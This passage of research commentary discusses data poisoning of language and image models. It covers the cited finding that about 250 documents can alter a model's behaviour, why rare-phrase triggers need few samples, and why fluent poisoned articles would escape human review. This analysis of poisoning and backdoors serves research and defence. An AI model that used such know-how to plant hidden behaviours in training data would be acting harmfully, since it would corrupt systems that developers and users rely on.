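For large language models, research has concentrated on how many poisoned samples an attacker needs. Mohus and colleagues cite a study by Souly and colleagues indicating that roughly 250 documents can manipulate a model's behaviour, whatever the size of the model or its training set. In Nightshade, however, the number of poisoned samples needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept. This may be because an attack that relies on a rare phrase competes with almost no clean examples of it, while an attack on the word "dog" has to outweigh everything the model has learned about dogs.

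Poisoned documents can be few without looking natural or overlapping with other documents in feature space. Xu and colleagues go further and say that people can identify poisoned text by reading it. That is plausible for strange wording or an obvious trigger, but less so for a fluent article with one false claim that the reader can't check. Someone also has to read the document, and nobody can read more than a tiny part of a large language model's training text.
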